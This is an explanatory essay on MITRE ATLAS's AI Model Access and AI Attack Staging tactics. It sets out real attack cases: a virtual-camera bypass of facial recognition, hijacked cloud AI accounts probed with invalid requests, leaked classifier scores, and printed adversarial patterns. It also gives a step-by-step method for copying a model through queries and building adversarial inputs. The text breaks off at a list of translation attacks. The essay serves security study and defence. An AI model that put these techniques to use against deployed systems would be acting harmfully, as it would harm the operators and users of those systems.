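# AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging: the two MITRE ATLAS tactics without ATT&CK counterparts

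## What the two tactics are and how they differ from ATT&CK

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. It is published by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older and better-known catalogue of attacks on ordinary computers and networks. Both catalogues are matrices. Each column represents a tactic, which is something an attacker wants to achieve, such as getting into a network or stealing data, and lists the methods for achieving it. The July 2026 release of ATLAS had 16 columns, 14 of which have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers ways of reaching a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparing an attack on one.

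### Tactics, techniques and kill chains

MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, "grounded in real-world observations". A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal and forms a column of the matrix. A technique is a way of achieving that goal. In the tactic Credential Access, for example, the attacker wants account names and passwords, and one technique is to copy the passwords that an operating system holds in memory. *ATLAS STIX Based Framework for AI*, dogesec's technical guide to the ATLAS data, describes the tactic as the "why" of a technique. One technique can serve several tactics. ATLAS lists phishing (sending deceptive messages) under both Initial Access and Lateral Movement because it can get an attacker into an organisation and, later, from one account to the next. Many techniques also have narrower variants called sub-techniques.

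The order of the columns comes from the kill chain, which describes an attack as a sequence of stages, each dependent on the earlier ones. An attacker might send an employee a false invoice that runs a program on the employee's computer when opened, then steal an administrator's password, move to the file server and copy the files out. A defender who stops any stage also stops the ones after it. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, Rees's study aid for security exams, has learners read the columns from left to right for this reason.

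HiddenLayer, an AI security company, points out that ATT&CK tactics therefore carry a double meaning. Exfiltration is a phase of an attack, and it is also what the attacker wants at that point. In an office network the two meanings rarely come apart, because nobody can copy files from a server before reaching it. With an AI model they can. An attacker may need access to the model while preparing the attack and again while carrying it out, yet a matrix has only one place for the column. (MITRE puts AI Model Access fourth and AI Attack Staging thirteenth.)

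### Training a model and querying it

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a large set of numbers that are set by training rather than written by hand. To train a malware classifier, a program that judges whether a file is dangerous, developers collect many files labelled "malicious" or "harmless", have the model predict each label, and adjust the parameters slightly after each round to improve the predictions. When the results are good enough, they stop adjusting the parameters and put the model into use.

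From then on people query it. A query is one input and the output it produces, here a file and its score. Programs usually send queries through an inference API, an interface that the operator provides. People query a language model the same way, except that both the input and the output are text. Querying a model doesn't change its parameters.

An attacker who can tamper with the training data can change what the model learns. With query access alone, the attacker can't change the model, but each answer reveals a little about how it makes decisions, and the attacker may be able to send thousands of queries. Security researchers call query-only access black-box access because the attacker sees only the model's outputs. With white-box access, the attacker also knows the model's architecture and parameters.

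Neither opening requires a software flaw or a stolen password. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) cite this sort of gap as the reason for a separate catalogue. They argue that conventional security models remain essential but do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces.

### The definitions and the techniques under them

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file behind the catalogue, gives 13 May 2021 as the creation date of both tactics, which makes them its oldest tactic entries. The entries for the other 14 date from January 2022 or later, but ATLAS already had 16 tactics in October 2021, and all but these two came from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021). Until 2025 the two were called ML Model Access and ML Attack Staging, with "ML" for machine learning. An older copy of the data at MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat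 information, still has similar technique names, such as "ML Model Inference API Access".

MITRE defines AI Model Access as the attempt to gain some level of access to an AI model. The attacker can use that access to learn about the model, develop an attack or feed the model data. Access ranges from full knowledge of the model's internals to access to the physical place where its input data is collected. An attacker may have to get into the computer that houses the model, or may reach the model through a public API or a product that uses it. MITRE adds that attackers may use different levels of access during one attack, from staging it to harming the target, which fits poorly with the idea of a stage that happens only once.

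In AI Attack Staging, the attacker uses knowledge of the target system and access to it to tailor the attack. MITRE's examples are training proxy models (stand-ins for the target that the attacker controls), poisoning the target model and crafting adversarial data (inputs altered so that the model produces the output the attacker wants). MITRE considers the tactic hard to mitigate because attackers can do part of this work on their own machines. Training a proxy model there is preparation, but poisoning the target changes the victim's own model, and a defender could in principle detect it.

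In July 2026 the two tactics held ten techniques between them.

| Tactic | Technique | What the attacker does | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Model Access | AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040) | Sends queries through the model's API | Realized |
| AI Model Access | AI-Enabled Product or Service (AML.T0047) | Reaches the model through a product that has it inside | Realized |
| AI Model Access | Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041) | Changes the surroundings from which the model's input comes | Demonstrated |
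| AI Model Access | Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044) | Obtains the architecture and parameters | Demonstrated |
| AI Attack Staging | Create Proxy AI Model (AML.T0005) | Trains or obtains a stand-in for the target | Demonstrated |
| AI Attack Staging | Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) | Alters the model or the files that come with it | Realized |
| AI Attack Staging | Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) | Alters an input to get the desired output | Realized |
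| AI Attack Staging | Verify Attack (AML.T0042) | Tries the attack out on the target or on a copy | Demonstrated |
| AI Attack Staging | Generate Deepfakes (AML.T0088) and Generate Malicious Commands (AML.T0102) | Uses generative AI as a tool | Realized (Generate Deepfakes) |

Generate Deepfakes and Generate Malicious Commands differ from the rest in that AI is the attacker's instrument and need not be the target.

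The last column labels each technique by how much evidence there is for it. MITRE introduced the labels in September 2025 and defines them in its *Updates* (2025). A technique is feasible if researchers have shown that it works in a research or academic setting. It is demonstrated if it has worked against a realistic AI-enabled system, either in a demonstration or in a red team exercise, where security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. It is realized, the highest label, if a real attacker has used it in at least one real incident. The labels do not measure how dangerous a technique is or how often attackers use it.

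The table's labels also need to be read together with those of the sub-techniques, because a technique can be labelled "realized" when only one of its sub-techniques is. Craft Adversarial Data is labelled realized, but the only one of its five sub-techniques with that label is Manual Modification, in which the attacker changes an input by hand through trial and error. The three that compute the change with an algorithm, which most of the research literature is about, are labelled "demonstrated", as is inserting a backdoor trigger (a pattern that sets off behaviour hidden in the model earlier). Manipulate AI Model is also labelled realized, but its only realized sub-technique is Embed Malware, which hides ordinary malicious code in a model file and exploits the file format without changing the model's behaviour. Poison AI Model, which does change that behaviour, is labelled demonstrated. The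 "realized" labels in the table therefore don't show that criminals are known to run the algorithms from the research papers.

Nine of the ten techniques belong to no other tactic. Create Proxy AI Model, for instance, appears only under AI Attack Staging, even though a proxy model is a resource and ATLAS has a Resource Development tactic. The exception is Manipulate AI Model, which MITRE also places under Persistence because the attacker's changes remain in the altered model. Training Data Poisoning appears only under Persistence, although the definition of AI Attack Staging seems to cover it.

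### Access to a model compared with Initial Access

Initial Access is the obvious candidate for an ATT&CK counterpart to AI Model Access. In ATT&CK, it means getting a first foothold inside a victim's network. ATLAS also includes the tactic, with a reference to the ATT&CK original, and MITRE describes it there as gaining an "initial foothold within the system". The attacker starts outside a boundary and can cross it through phishing, stolen passwords or flaws in web servers.

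A model behind a public API has no boundary of this kind for its customers. If a company sells the malware classifier as an online service, an attacker can sign up, pay, and submit files like everyone else. MITRE's description of AI Model Inference API Access uses the phrase "legitimate access to the inference API". The operator's security staff have no break-in to detect, yet the attacker can now collect an unlimited, or at least large, number of answers from the target, which the next steps depend on. Physical Environment Access is even further from the intrusions ATT&CK describes. Without touching a computer, an attacker can stick a printed pattern on a road sign so that a camera picks it up and a vehicle's model misreads the sign.

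ATT&CK's Valid Accounts technique covers the use of stolen credentials, and ATLAS applies it to API keys for AI services, so it describes an attacker who steals a customer's key well enough. Establish Accounts, an ATT&CK technique under Resource Development, covers opening accounts with online services, and MITRE mentions in the ATLAS version that attackers may do this to get resources for AI Attack Staging. This is closer to the case of a paying customer, but it records only that the attacker has an account, not what the account provides. Which attacks are possible depends on whether the account gives scores to several decimal places, only a yes or no, or the whole model as a download.

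ATT&CK already covers attacks on systems that are open to the public, such as websites. In its technique Exploit Public-Facing Application, which ATLAS has adopted, an attacker sends a specially made request to a public server and gains a foothold by making the server do something its owner never intended. An attacker who copies a model by querying it may also use a public service, but may send only ordinary requests, each of which the service answers as its operator intended. The harm comes from the accumulated responses, and no single request need stand out as the exploit.

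The argument is much weaker for Full AI Model Access when the attacker obtains the model by breaking into the server that stores it. Initial Access, Collection and Exfiltration then describe each step of the theft, as they would for a customer database, and AI Model Access adds only a name for the result.

One could also doubt that access to a model is a goal. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft classification of attacks on machine learning from the US standards body NIST, sorts attacks by the stage of the model's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Under such a scheme, being able to query a model is a capability and knowing its parameters is knowledge. Both describe the attacker's situation rather than what the attacker is trying to achieve. ATT&CK has no category for such things other than tactics, and ATLAS inherited its format.

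### Staging compared with ATT&CK's forms of preparation

AI Attack Staging has more candidate counterparts because ATT&CK devotes a whole tactic, Resource Development, to preparation. This tactic covers making, buying or stealing what an operation will need, such as servers, accounts and software. ATLAS also uses it for AI, including renting graphics processors to compute an attack and downloading a public model or dataset.

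Resource Development does not cover the target's role in preparing an attack. An attacker can use a rented server against any victim, but to replicate a private model, the attacker has to query that model repeatedly and train a copy on its answers. Not everything under AI Attack Staging involves the target in this way. An attacker can also use an off-the-shelf model as the proxy and never contact the target while preparing. Downloading the model then falls under Resource Development and using it as a proxy falls under AI Attack Staging, so one piece of work is split between two columns that are far apart in the matrix.

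In ATT&CK, the Develop Capabilities technique, part of Resource Development, mainly covers writing malware and exploits (code that takes advantage of a particular flaw). An adversarial input is fairly similar to an exploit, because the attacker makes it in advance for a known weakness and uses it later. ATLAS has its own Develop Capabilities, with a sub-technique called Adversarial AI Attacks that includes "custom made attacks for the victim model". This is hard to separate clearly from Craft Adversarial Data. Even if MITRE means the method by the first and the finished input by the second, an attacker who tunes a method to one classifier until it produces a file that passes as harmless has done both. The ATT&CK technique does not cover testing the attack on the live target before using it in earnest, which ATLAS calls Verify Attack, or altering the victim's model.

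Stage Capabilities, also under Resource Development, sounds the most like AI Attack Staging but differs from it the most. In ATT&CK, staging a capability means putting a finished tool, unchanged, where the operation will need it, for example by uploading malware to a web server from which victims will later download it. Staging in ATLAS means tailoring the tool to its target. The closest match to Stage Capabilities in ATLAS is Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, which involves putting tampered datasets and similar artifacts where victims will pick them up. MITRE also files it under Resource Development.

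MITRE's cross-references support this distinction. The July 2026 file gives an ATT&CK technique number for Develop Capabilities, Obtain Capabilities, Acquire Infrastructure and Establish Accounts. It gives none for the four access techniques, or for Create Proxy AI Model, Manipulate AI Model, Craft Adversarial Data or Verify Attack. The case for a separate tactic is weaker for staging than for access. ATT&CK already covers preparing for an attack, and most of the staging techniques could conceivably be added under Resource Development, but it has no concept of a target that attackers may lawfully query as often as they like.

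### What changed in ATT&CK in 2026

MITRE made two revisions to ATT&CK in 2026 that affect the comparison. Version 19, released on 28 April, split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth, which covers hiding from defenders, and Defense Impairment, which covers disabling their means of detection (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). The Enterprise matrix, the part of ATT&CK for company networks, has had 15 tactics since then.

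ATLAS had not adopted this change by July. Its Defense Evasion tactic kept the old name and pointed to the ATT&CK number TA0005, which, as the security company SCYTHE notes, now belongs to Stealth. Defense Impairment has the new number TA0112, and no ATLAS tactic refers to it. ATT&CK therefore has one tactic without a counterpart in ATLAS, a gap that updating a cross-reference would close. The two ATLAS tactics without counterparts in ATT&CK have lacked them since 2021.

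Version 20 followed on 13 October 2026 and extended ATT&CK's own coverage of AI. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October announce "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" for the Enterprise matrix and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The matrix grew from 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques in version 19 to 227 and 479, matching the nine additions that Rees counts. These include prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in a language model's input that make it act against the wishes of its user or operator. The Japanese security writer 三村 (2026), in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, also lists the theft of information through AI agents, models that can operate other software.

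ATLAS has long listed prompt injection under Execution, and it lists stealing data through an agent under Exfiltration. Neither is a form of model access or staging, and prompt injection presupposes that the attacker has some way to get text to the model. Execution and Exfiltration both come from ATT&CK, so MITRE could fit the two additions into existing columns. The number of Enterprise tactics stayed at 15, and ATT&CK still has no column for reaching a model or tailoring an attack to one.

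## Four ways of reaching a model

MITRE names the four techniques under AI Model Access after the route an attacker takes to the model. What the attacker can do also depends on how much detail the model's answers contain, which may differ between customers of the same service.

### Labels, scores and gradients

A level of access can be defined precisely by the function that the attacker can evaluate. Suppose a malware classifier with parameters θ gives each file x a score s(x, θ) between 0 and 1, and labels the file malicious if the score is above 0.5. With label-only access, the attacker chooses x and learns whether s(x, θ) is above 0.5. With score access, the attacker learns the value of s(x, θ). With full access, the attacker knows θ and can calculate any file's score on their own. They can also calculate the gradient, which is the score's rate of change with respect to each number in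 the input.

The difference matters because many attacks proceed by small improvements. If a change to a file lowers its score from 0.93 to 0.88, an attacker who gets scores knows that the change helped, while one who gets only labels sees "malicious" both times. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, while a whole-number score from 1 to 999 can carry almost ten. The gradient is more useful still because it gives the effect of slightly changing each number in the input, whereas the straightforward way of estimating it from scores takes an extra query for each number.

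Access to language models has similar levels. A language model calculates a probability for each token (a word or part of one) that could come next, and the system then picks one. An API that returns only the finished text gives roughly the equivalent of label-only access. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, which serve as scores.

An attacker can work out labels from scores, and scores from parameters, so each level in the table also permits the attacks in the rows above it.

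| Access | What the attacker can evaluate | Attacks it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | Whether s(x, θ) is above the threshold, for any x | Listing the model's classes; changing an input by trial and error; testing a finished attack; training a copy on the labels |
| Scores or log-probabilities | s(x, θ), for any x | Finding an adversarial input by following changes in the score; reconstructing training data; inferring from the scores whether a record was in the training data |
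| Parameters | s(x, θ) and its gradient, for any x, on the attacker's own computer | Calculating an adversarial input directly; testing it out of the owner's sight; preparing an altered version of the model |

MITRE labels the two attacks on training data as feasible, which means the evidence for them comes from research settings. The first two rows also overlap, since some methods of checking whether a record was in the training data use a proxy model in place of the target's scores.

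The table leaves out how inputs reach the model the victim is running. An attacker who knows θ may be unable to submit inputs to that model, and one who can hold a picture in front of its camera may never see an output.

### The inference API

An attacker with AI Model Inference API Access is usually a customer or has a customer's key. The attacker can send any input the API accepts, as often as the operator's limits and the attacker's budget allow, and gets back whatever the operator has decided to return. The operator can log each query with its account, time, input and output, which is a more complete record than any other route leaves. The record may not help much, because an attacker who only wants to test a finished attack needs very few queries, and MITRE notes that this makes the testing hard to detect.

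The record may also be held by a company other than the one attacked. Many companies build their products on the same few foundation models, large general-purpose models that are too expensive for most companies to train, and the products share those models' weaknesses. An attacker can look for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse) through an ordinary account with the model's provider and then use it on another company's product. Similarly, in one ATLAS case study, researchers wanted to plant a prompt in an AI email assistant that would copy itself into the assistant's replies, and they first tested prompts on the public API of the underlying model. The company that runs such an assistant would have no record of these tests, because they take place on the model provider's servers.

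### Products with AI inside

The technique AI-Enabled Product or Service covers attackers who reach a model only through a product that uses it, such as an email filter or an identity check. When the attacker submits u, the product converts it into a model input p(u), the model computes the score s(p(u), θ), and the product uses a function d to turn that score into an action. The attacker can therefore evaluate only d(s(p(u), θ)), which obscures both the model's input and its score.

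The first step is preprocessing. An app that shrinks each photo before classifying it discards fine detail, perhaps including the attacker's changes, and turns many different photos into the same input. A filter may also reject a submission before it reaches the model, and the attacker may mistake what this reveals about the filter for information about the model. The product may then reduce the model's score to "blocked" or "delivered", or tell the sender nothing. If the answer arrives days later, an attacker can try only a few variants and has trouble telling which change made the difference.

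Products also tend to have more than one safeguard. In one case in the ATLAS data, phishing sites with blurred, cropped or otherwise altered company logos got past a model that compares images, but other parts of the detection system recognised the sites. Someone who saw only the outcome would have concluded that the altered logos did not work.

This protection does little if the product leaks information about its model, as several have. Proofpoint's email protection system wrote its model's scores into email headers. Researchers at Silent Break Security collected these scores by sending many emails through the system; one of the scores generally ran from 1 to 999. Researchers at Skylight Cyber switched on detailed logging in Cylance's antivirus software and could read how it scored files. They also discovered a second model whose favourable verdicts overrode those of the first. Kaspersky's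 antimalware product kept its model in the cloud but extracted each file's features on the user's computer. Kaspersky's own researchers took the local part apart and learned which features the model used, although the model itself remained a black box to them. In the first two cases, the product revealed more than an API that returns only labels.

A weak check can also be beaten when its output reveals little. One man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California using stolen identities. He obtained fake driving licences with photos of himself in wigs, and took matching selfies for the identity-verification company ID.me. He only needed to know whether a claim went through, and dozens did, for at least $3.4 million.

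A vendor can log every submission to a product that runs in its cloud. If the product runs on the attacker's own computer, the vendor may have no record of the tests unless the software reports back.

### The physical environment

With Physical Environment Access, the attacker changes what a camera or other sensor records rather than sending the model a file. Light reflects off the object, the sensor converts it into pixels, and software crops or compresses the image, all outside the attacker's control. A pattern that works as a digital file can fail once printed because the printer shifts its colours or the person wearing it turns sideways.

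MITRE lists the equipment for such attacks under Resource Development: patterned stickers and T-shirts, disguises, decoys, and laser pointers and light bulbs that disturb the sensor. MITRE's own red team used a printed pattern against a commercial face identification service. The team logged in with a valid account and queried the API to find out which people the model could identify. It then trained a proxy model on public data, used it to calculate a pattern that would tolerate changes in viewing conditions, printed the pattern and placed it in view of the system. The service misidentified the face as planned. The team used API access to gather information and needed physical access only to deliver the pattern.

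An attacker who tries to reach a model through the physical environment may learn nothing from the attempt, or only whether a door opens. The system's owner may keep the images but has no account to link them to.

Physical attacks do not require any calculation. According to the OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025), local government employees in Wenzhou wore printed masks of absent colleagues' faces to clock in for them. Surveillance cameras caught them. MITRE labels Physical Environment Access "demonstrated", but an incident like this seems to meet MITRE's definition of the higher label, "realized".

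The attack on the Shanghai tax office's facial recognition service looks like another physical attack, but it isn't one. Two men got past the service with videos made from photographs of other people. The ATLAS data divides the attack, which the security team of the Chinese company Ant Group reported, into eight steps:

1. The men obtained identity data and high-definition photos of faces on an online black market (Reconnaissance).
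2. They used the data to register new accounts in the tax system (Resource Development).
3. They bought customised low-end mobile phones (Resource Development).
4. They obtained modified versions of Android and a virtual camera app, which feeds a video to other apps as if it came from the phone's camera (Resource Development).
5. They obtained software that turns a still photo into a video, with blinking eyes and similar effects (Resource Development).
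6. They used the virtual camera to present the video to the facial recognition service (AI Model Access).
7. The service accepted the video, and the men could act under the victim's identity (Initial Access).
8. They sent invoices to supposed clients through the tax system (Impact).

MITRE dates the start of the scheme to 2018 and reports that the men fraudulently collected $77 million. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China*, which relays Chinese press reports, puts the sum at 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million, and adds that Shanghai authorities prosecuted both men. The two accounts differ on whose phones the men used. Biometric Update reports that they took over the phone cameras of other people who were trying to authenticate themselves, while MITRE reports that they used their own phones, which fits better with the black-market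 photos.

MITRE files the sixth step under AI-Enabled Product or Service. This seems right, since the men replaced the camera's output with a file, which avoided the problems of printing, lighting and angle. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* describes a similar attack by the red team of iProov, an identity-verification company, and contrasts it with "presentation attacks", in which the attacker shows something to a real camera. Better lighting or a second camera may expose a mask, but to stop an injected video, the service has to verify that the images came from a camera. The attack has also become easier. The men in Shanghai needed modified phones, while a later ATLAS case describes a virtual camera app that runs on ordinary Android devices.

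### Full access, with and without permission

Full AI Model Access includes the model's architecture, its parameters and the complete list of its classes. The attacker can run the model privately and inspect its internal calculations as well as its answers. The owner can at best log when the attacker obtains the model.

Attackers can sometimes obtain a model without breaking in. An app that runs a model on the phone has to deliver that model to every user, so researchers downloaded Android apps from Google Play and extracted the models inside. They found 54 apps that were vulnerable to their attack, including apps for recognising cash and authenticating faces. Researchers at Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private container registries (stores of packaged software) open to the internet, with 1,453 different AI models in the packages they downloaded. In another exercise, a researcher registered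 an account in a company's name on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Employees thought the account was genuine and uploaded private models to it.

These cases also show that read access to a model is separate from write access. The Android researchers could alter their own copies, but a real attacker would still have had to get the altered app onto victims' phones. About 70% of the exposed registries let outsiders write to them, so an attacker could have replaced the original package directly. ATLAS has no separate technique for write access to a model.

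When a developer publishes a model's weights (the bulk of its parameters), everyone has full access with the developer's permission. There is no intrusion to detect, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Theft usually can't be undone either, but the owner had a chance to prevent it and loses exclusive use of a model that was expensive to train.

The attacker's calculations are the same however the weights were obtained, but it matters whether the victim uses those same weights. Someone who steals a company's production model has the exact target, while someone who downloads an open model may have only the starting point, because the company may have trained it further on private data and added its own filters. In that case, full access to the published model gives only partial knowledge of the target. If the company runs the published model unchanged, the attacker has an exact copy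 before choosing a victim.

ATLAS does not treat open weights consistently. It classifies downloading a public model as Acquire Public AI Artifacts, a technique under Resource Development. In the Android case, it records the researchers' download as that technique and what they learned from it as Full AI Model Access. In another case, researchers downloaded the open language model GPT-J-6B and edited its weights so that it would name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They also had full access to the model, but MITRE records no AI Model Access step.

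### Stolen and resold accounts

Attackers can also reach an API through somebody else's account. In the case MITRE calls LLM Jacking, attackers exploited a known flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites, and found unsecured credentials for cloud services on the victims' systems. They used a tool that checks keys in bulk to find out which language models each account could use, then confirmed this by sending requests with an invalid maximum answer length of −1. An account without permission would have produced an "access denied" error, so the attackers could test their access without having the model write anything. They also checked whether the account holder was logging prompts. Finally, they set up a reverse proxy, a server that passes on other people's requests, so that they could sell access to the models. The victims' bills could run to thousands of dollars a day.

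In March 2026 MITRE added an entry, AI Service Proxies, for the services that such sellers supply. These services resell access to AI models, including the most advanced ones. Buyers use them to write phishing messages, generate malicious commands, or collect answers on a large scale to copy a model. The proxies spread their traffic over many accounts and several cloud platforms, which makes abuse hard to detect and block. The model's provider can still log every query, but the buyer's name does not appear, and the account may be in a theft victim's name.

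ATLAS lists the proxies under Resource Development, as acquired infrastructure. This makes sense when a buyer wants phishing messages, because the model is only a tool. It makes less sense when the buyer wants to copy the model, because the model is then the target and the proxy is the way to reach it, which AI Model Access is supposed to cover. The LLM Jacking case has no AI Model Access step either, although the attackers gained access to the models and tested that access.

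### Access as an event and as exposure

The tactic has a place for attackers who need no break-in, such as Silent Break's researchers, who had only to send emails.

But the column mixes conditions with actions. Placing a printed pattern in front of a camera is an action, and a defender could say when it happened. Knowing the parameters of an open model is a condition that may have held for years before anyone planned an attack. A customer's permission to use an API is also a condition. Hamin's separate categories for knowledge and capabilities avoid the problem.

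The four techniques can also overlap. API access is an interface, a product is an interface with other software around it, physical access is a way of supplying inputs, and full access is knowledge of the model. Attackers combine them, as MITRE's red team did with the API and the printed pattern. In a Microsoft exercise, a red team stole a model from an internal service, used it to prepare adversarial inputs offline, and submitted them through an exposed API. The team needed both the stolen model and the API, but MITRE classifies only the API use as AI Model Access and puts the theft under Collection and Exfiltration.

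The entries also omit the level of access defined at the start. None of the four techniques has sub-techniques, so ATLAS has no standard way to record whether an attacker got labels or scores. The Proofpoint and ID.me cases carry the same technique number, although Proofpoint gave out a detailed score for each email and ID.me only accepted or rejected a claim. A record of each attack would be more informative if it included which inputs the attacker could supply, which outputs came back, what the attacker knew about the model, and whether the attacker could change it.

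A defender might reply that this misses the purpose of the column. A security team that works through the matrix needs a place to write down who can query its models, what the answers contain, where the cameras are and who has the weights. The team can act on these whether they are goals or conditions. For example, the scores in Proofpoint's headers were a standing condition, but the US government's National Vulnerability Database lists them as a flaw, and a vendor can stop sending scores to outsiders.

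This is a good reason to keep the column, but it also strengthens the case for recording labels and scores separately, since these outputs are the part of the exposure an owner can most easily change. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, will not help the team much further. It connects attacks with defences through the digital artifacts that both affect, such as files or network traffic, but its entries for three of the four techniques (*AI Model Inference API Access*, *AI-Enabled Product or Service* and *Full AI Model Access*) have no artifacts yet.

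## Building a proxy of the target model

An attacker who can only query a model can build or find a similar one and work on that instead. ATLAS calls the similar model a proxy, while research papers usually call it a surrogate or substitute. According to MITRE, attackers use proxies to "simulate complete access to the target model in a fully offline manner".

### What a proxy is good for

An attacker who runs the proxy on their own computer can calculate its gradient and try thousands of variants of an input without paying for queries, running into a rate limit or leaving traces in the target's logs. They only have to send the target the finished inputs. But an adversarial example calculated on the proxy is useful only if it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target.

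An attack developed on a proxy can even work better than one developed on the target itself, because some defences leave the target's gradients close to zero without eliminating the inputs that fool it. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier of handwritten digits to resist changes of 0.15 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then attacked it with changes of 0.3. Changes calculated from the classifier's own gradient made it misread 10% of the images, while changes calculated on a proxy made it misread 39%. Training the classifier to resist changes of 0.3 reduced both figures to about 1%.

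### Where proxies come from

ATLAS divides Create Proxy AI Model into three sub-techniques, according to what the attacker starts with.

| Sub-technique | What the attacker starts with | Queries needed to get the proxy | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts | Data, architectures or models that resemble the target's | None | Demonstrated |
| Train Proxy via Replication | The target's answers | Hundreds to millions | Demonstrated |
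| Use Pre-Trained Model | A finished model made by someone else | None | Feasible |

In one ATLAS case, researchers used gathered artifacts to build a proxy because they wanted to disguise the web traffic between malware and the people controlling it. They found a paper describing a typical detection method and collected the headers of about 33 million harmless and 27 million malicious data packets. The proxy trained on these headers caught about 99% of the malicious traffic. The researchers then removed header fields that such traffic rarely needs and kept adjusting the packets until the detector judged them harmless with more than 80% confidence.

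In another case, researchers at Brown University rebuilt OpenAI's language model GPT-2 before OpenAI had released the full version. They worked from its published description, a similar public model called Grover, and a dataset they had recreated. MITRE classifies this as training a proxy, although the researchers did not use their copy to attack the original.

The boundaries between the sub-techniques are not always clear in the case records. When Kaspersky's researchers attacked their company's malware detector, they ran a collection of files through it, labelled each file with the detector's verdict, and trained proxies of several architectures on the labelled files. This is replication, but MITRE records only the general technique and lists the labelling under Resource Development.

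In a similar case, a Microsoft red team obtained the public base model of a new Microsoft product and sent queries to the public version. It also built an automated system that kept altering an image until the model misclassified it. MITRE records the queries as AI Model Inference API Access and lists no proxy step. If the public version was standing in for the product, the red team used an off-the-shelf proxy, and the third sub-technique should be labeled "demonstrated".

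### Training a substitute on the target's labels

To replicate a model, an attacker has to choose which inputs to send it. Sending every possible input is impossible because there are K^M possible images with M pixels that can each take K values. Papernot and colleagues found that proxies trained on the target's labels for random noise failed to learn the task, probably because noise does not resemble the images the target normally receives.

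Their solution was to start with a few realistic inputs and use the partly trained proxy to choose the next ones. The attacker needs only labels. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect a small set of seed inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture for the proxy that suits the task. For images, this could be a convolutional network, a type of neural network that looks for local patterns.
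3. Send each new input x to the target and record the label y that comes back.
4. Train the proxy from scratch on all the labelled inputs.
5. From each input, make a new one: x′ = x + λ · sign(∇F_y(x)). F_y(x) is the proxy's score for the label y, ∇F_y(x) is the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels, and λ is the step size, 0.1 in most of the experiments. Since the sign function keeps only the direction of each change, every pixel becomes lighter or darker by λ (or stays the same if the gradient there is zero).
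6. Add the new inputs to the set and return to step 3.

The researchers call step 5 Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, after the Jacobian, the matrix of gradients for all of a model's outputs. This step moves each input in a direction in which the proxy's output changes, because the attacker needs more of the target's outputs there to locate the boundaries between classes.

The set doubles in every round, so n seeds and ρ rounds of augmentation require n · 2^ρ queries. With 100 seeds, that is 6,400 queries after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. To save queries, the researchers also tried doubling the set for three rounds and then adding only 400 new, randomly chosen inputs per round, which reduced the total for ten rounds to 3,600.

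Their first commercial target was MetaMind, a company that trained image classifiers for customers. The researchers uploaded 50,000 images of digits, and MetaMind trained a model without revealing its architecture, parameters or training method. When the researchers started the proxy's training set with 150 other images from the same collection, MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples. When they started it with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the model misclassified 78.72%.

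They repeated the experiment with services from Amazon and Google, using either a neural network or logistic regression as the proxy. Logistic regression is a much simpler model that adds up a weighted contribution from each pixel. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that each service misclassified.

| Queries | Amazon, neural network proxy | Amazon, logistic regression proxy | Google, neural network proxy | Google, logistic regression proxy |
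|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 (with sampling) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Amazon's model was a form of logistic regression, which helps explain why the simple proxy did so well after only 800 queries. These results are now mainly of historical interest. All the targets in the commercial tests classified small greyscale images of single digits, and the attacks changed pixels by 0.3, a large change, though the digits remain readable.

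### Copying three commercial translators

Four years later, in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) replicated much larger models, the English–German translators of Google, Bing and Systran. These services returned translated text but no probabilities. ATLAS includes the work as a case study.

Researchers sent about 4.5 million English sentences from a public dataset through the Google, Bing and Systran translation services and trained imitation models on the German translations. They estimated that the data for such a model could cost as little as $10. They compared the copies with the originals using BLEU, a score of up to 100 that measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation. On news text, Google scored 32.0 and its copy 31.5, Bing 32.9 and its copy 32.4, and Systran 27.8 and its copy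 27.6. A copy of Google's Nepali–English translator scored 22.0, compared with 22.1 for the original and 15.1 for the best public system.

According to MITRE's case record, Wallace and colleagues first used published papers to identify the datasets and architectures behind the services, but in their own paper they write that they knew neither. They also checked that the services had not been trained on the sentences in their queries. Their preliminary tests suggest that not knowing the data or architecture made little difference. When they copied their own translation model using a different architecture and sentences from an unrelated field, the copy scored 33.8 against the original's 34.6, although it needed three times as much data.

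The researchers then looked for errors in the copies. Since they had the copies' parameters, they could use the gradient to pick promising word replacements, test them privately, and submit the results to the real services. They tried four kinds of attack:

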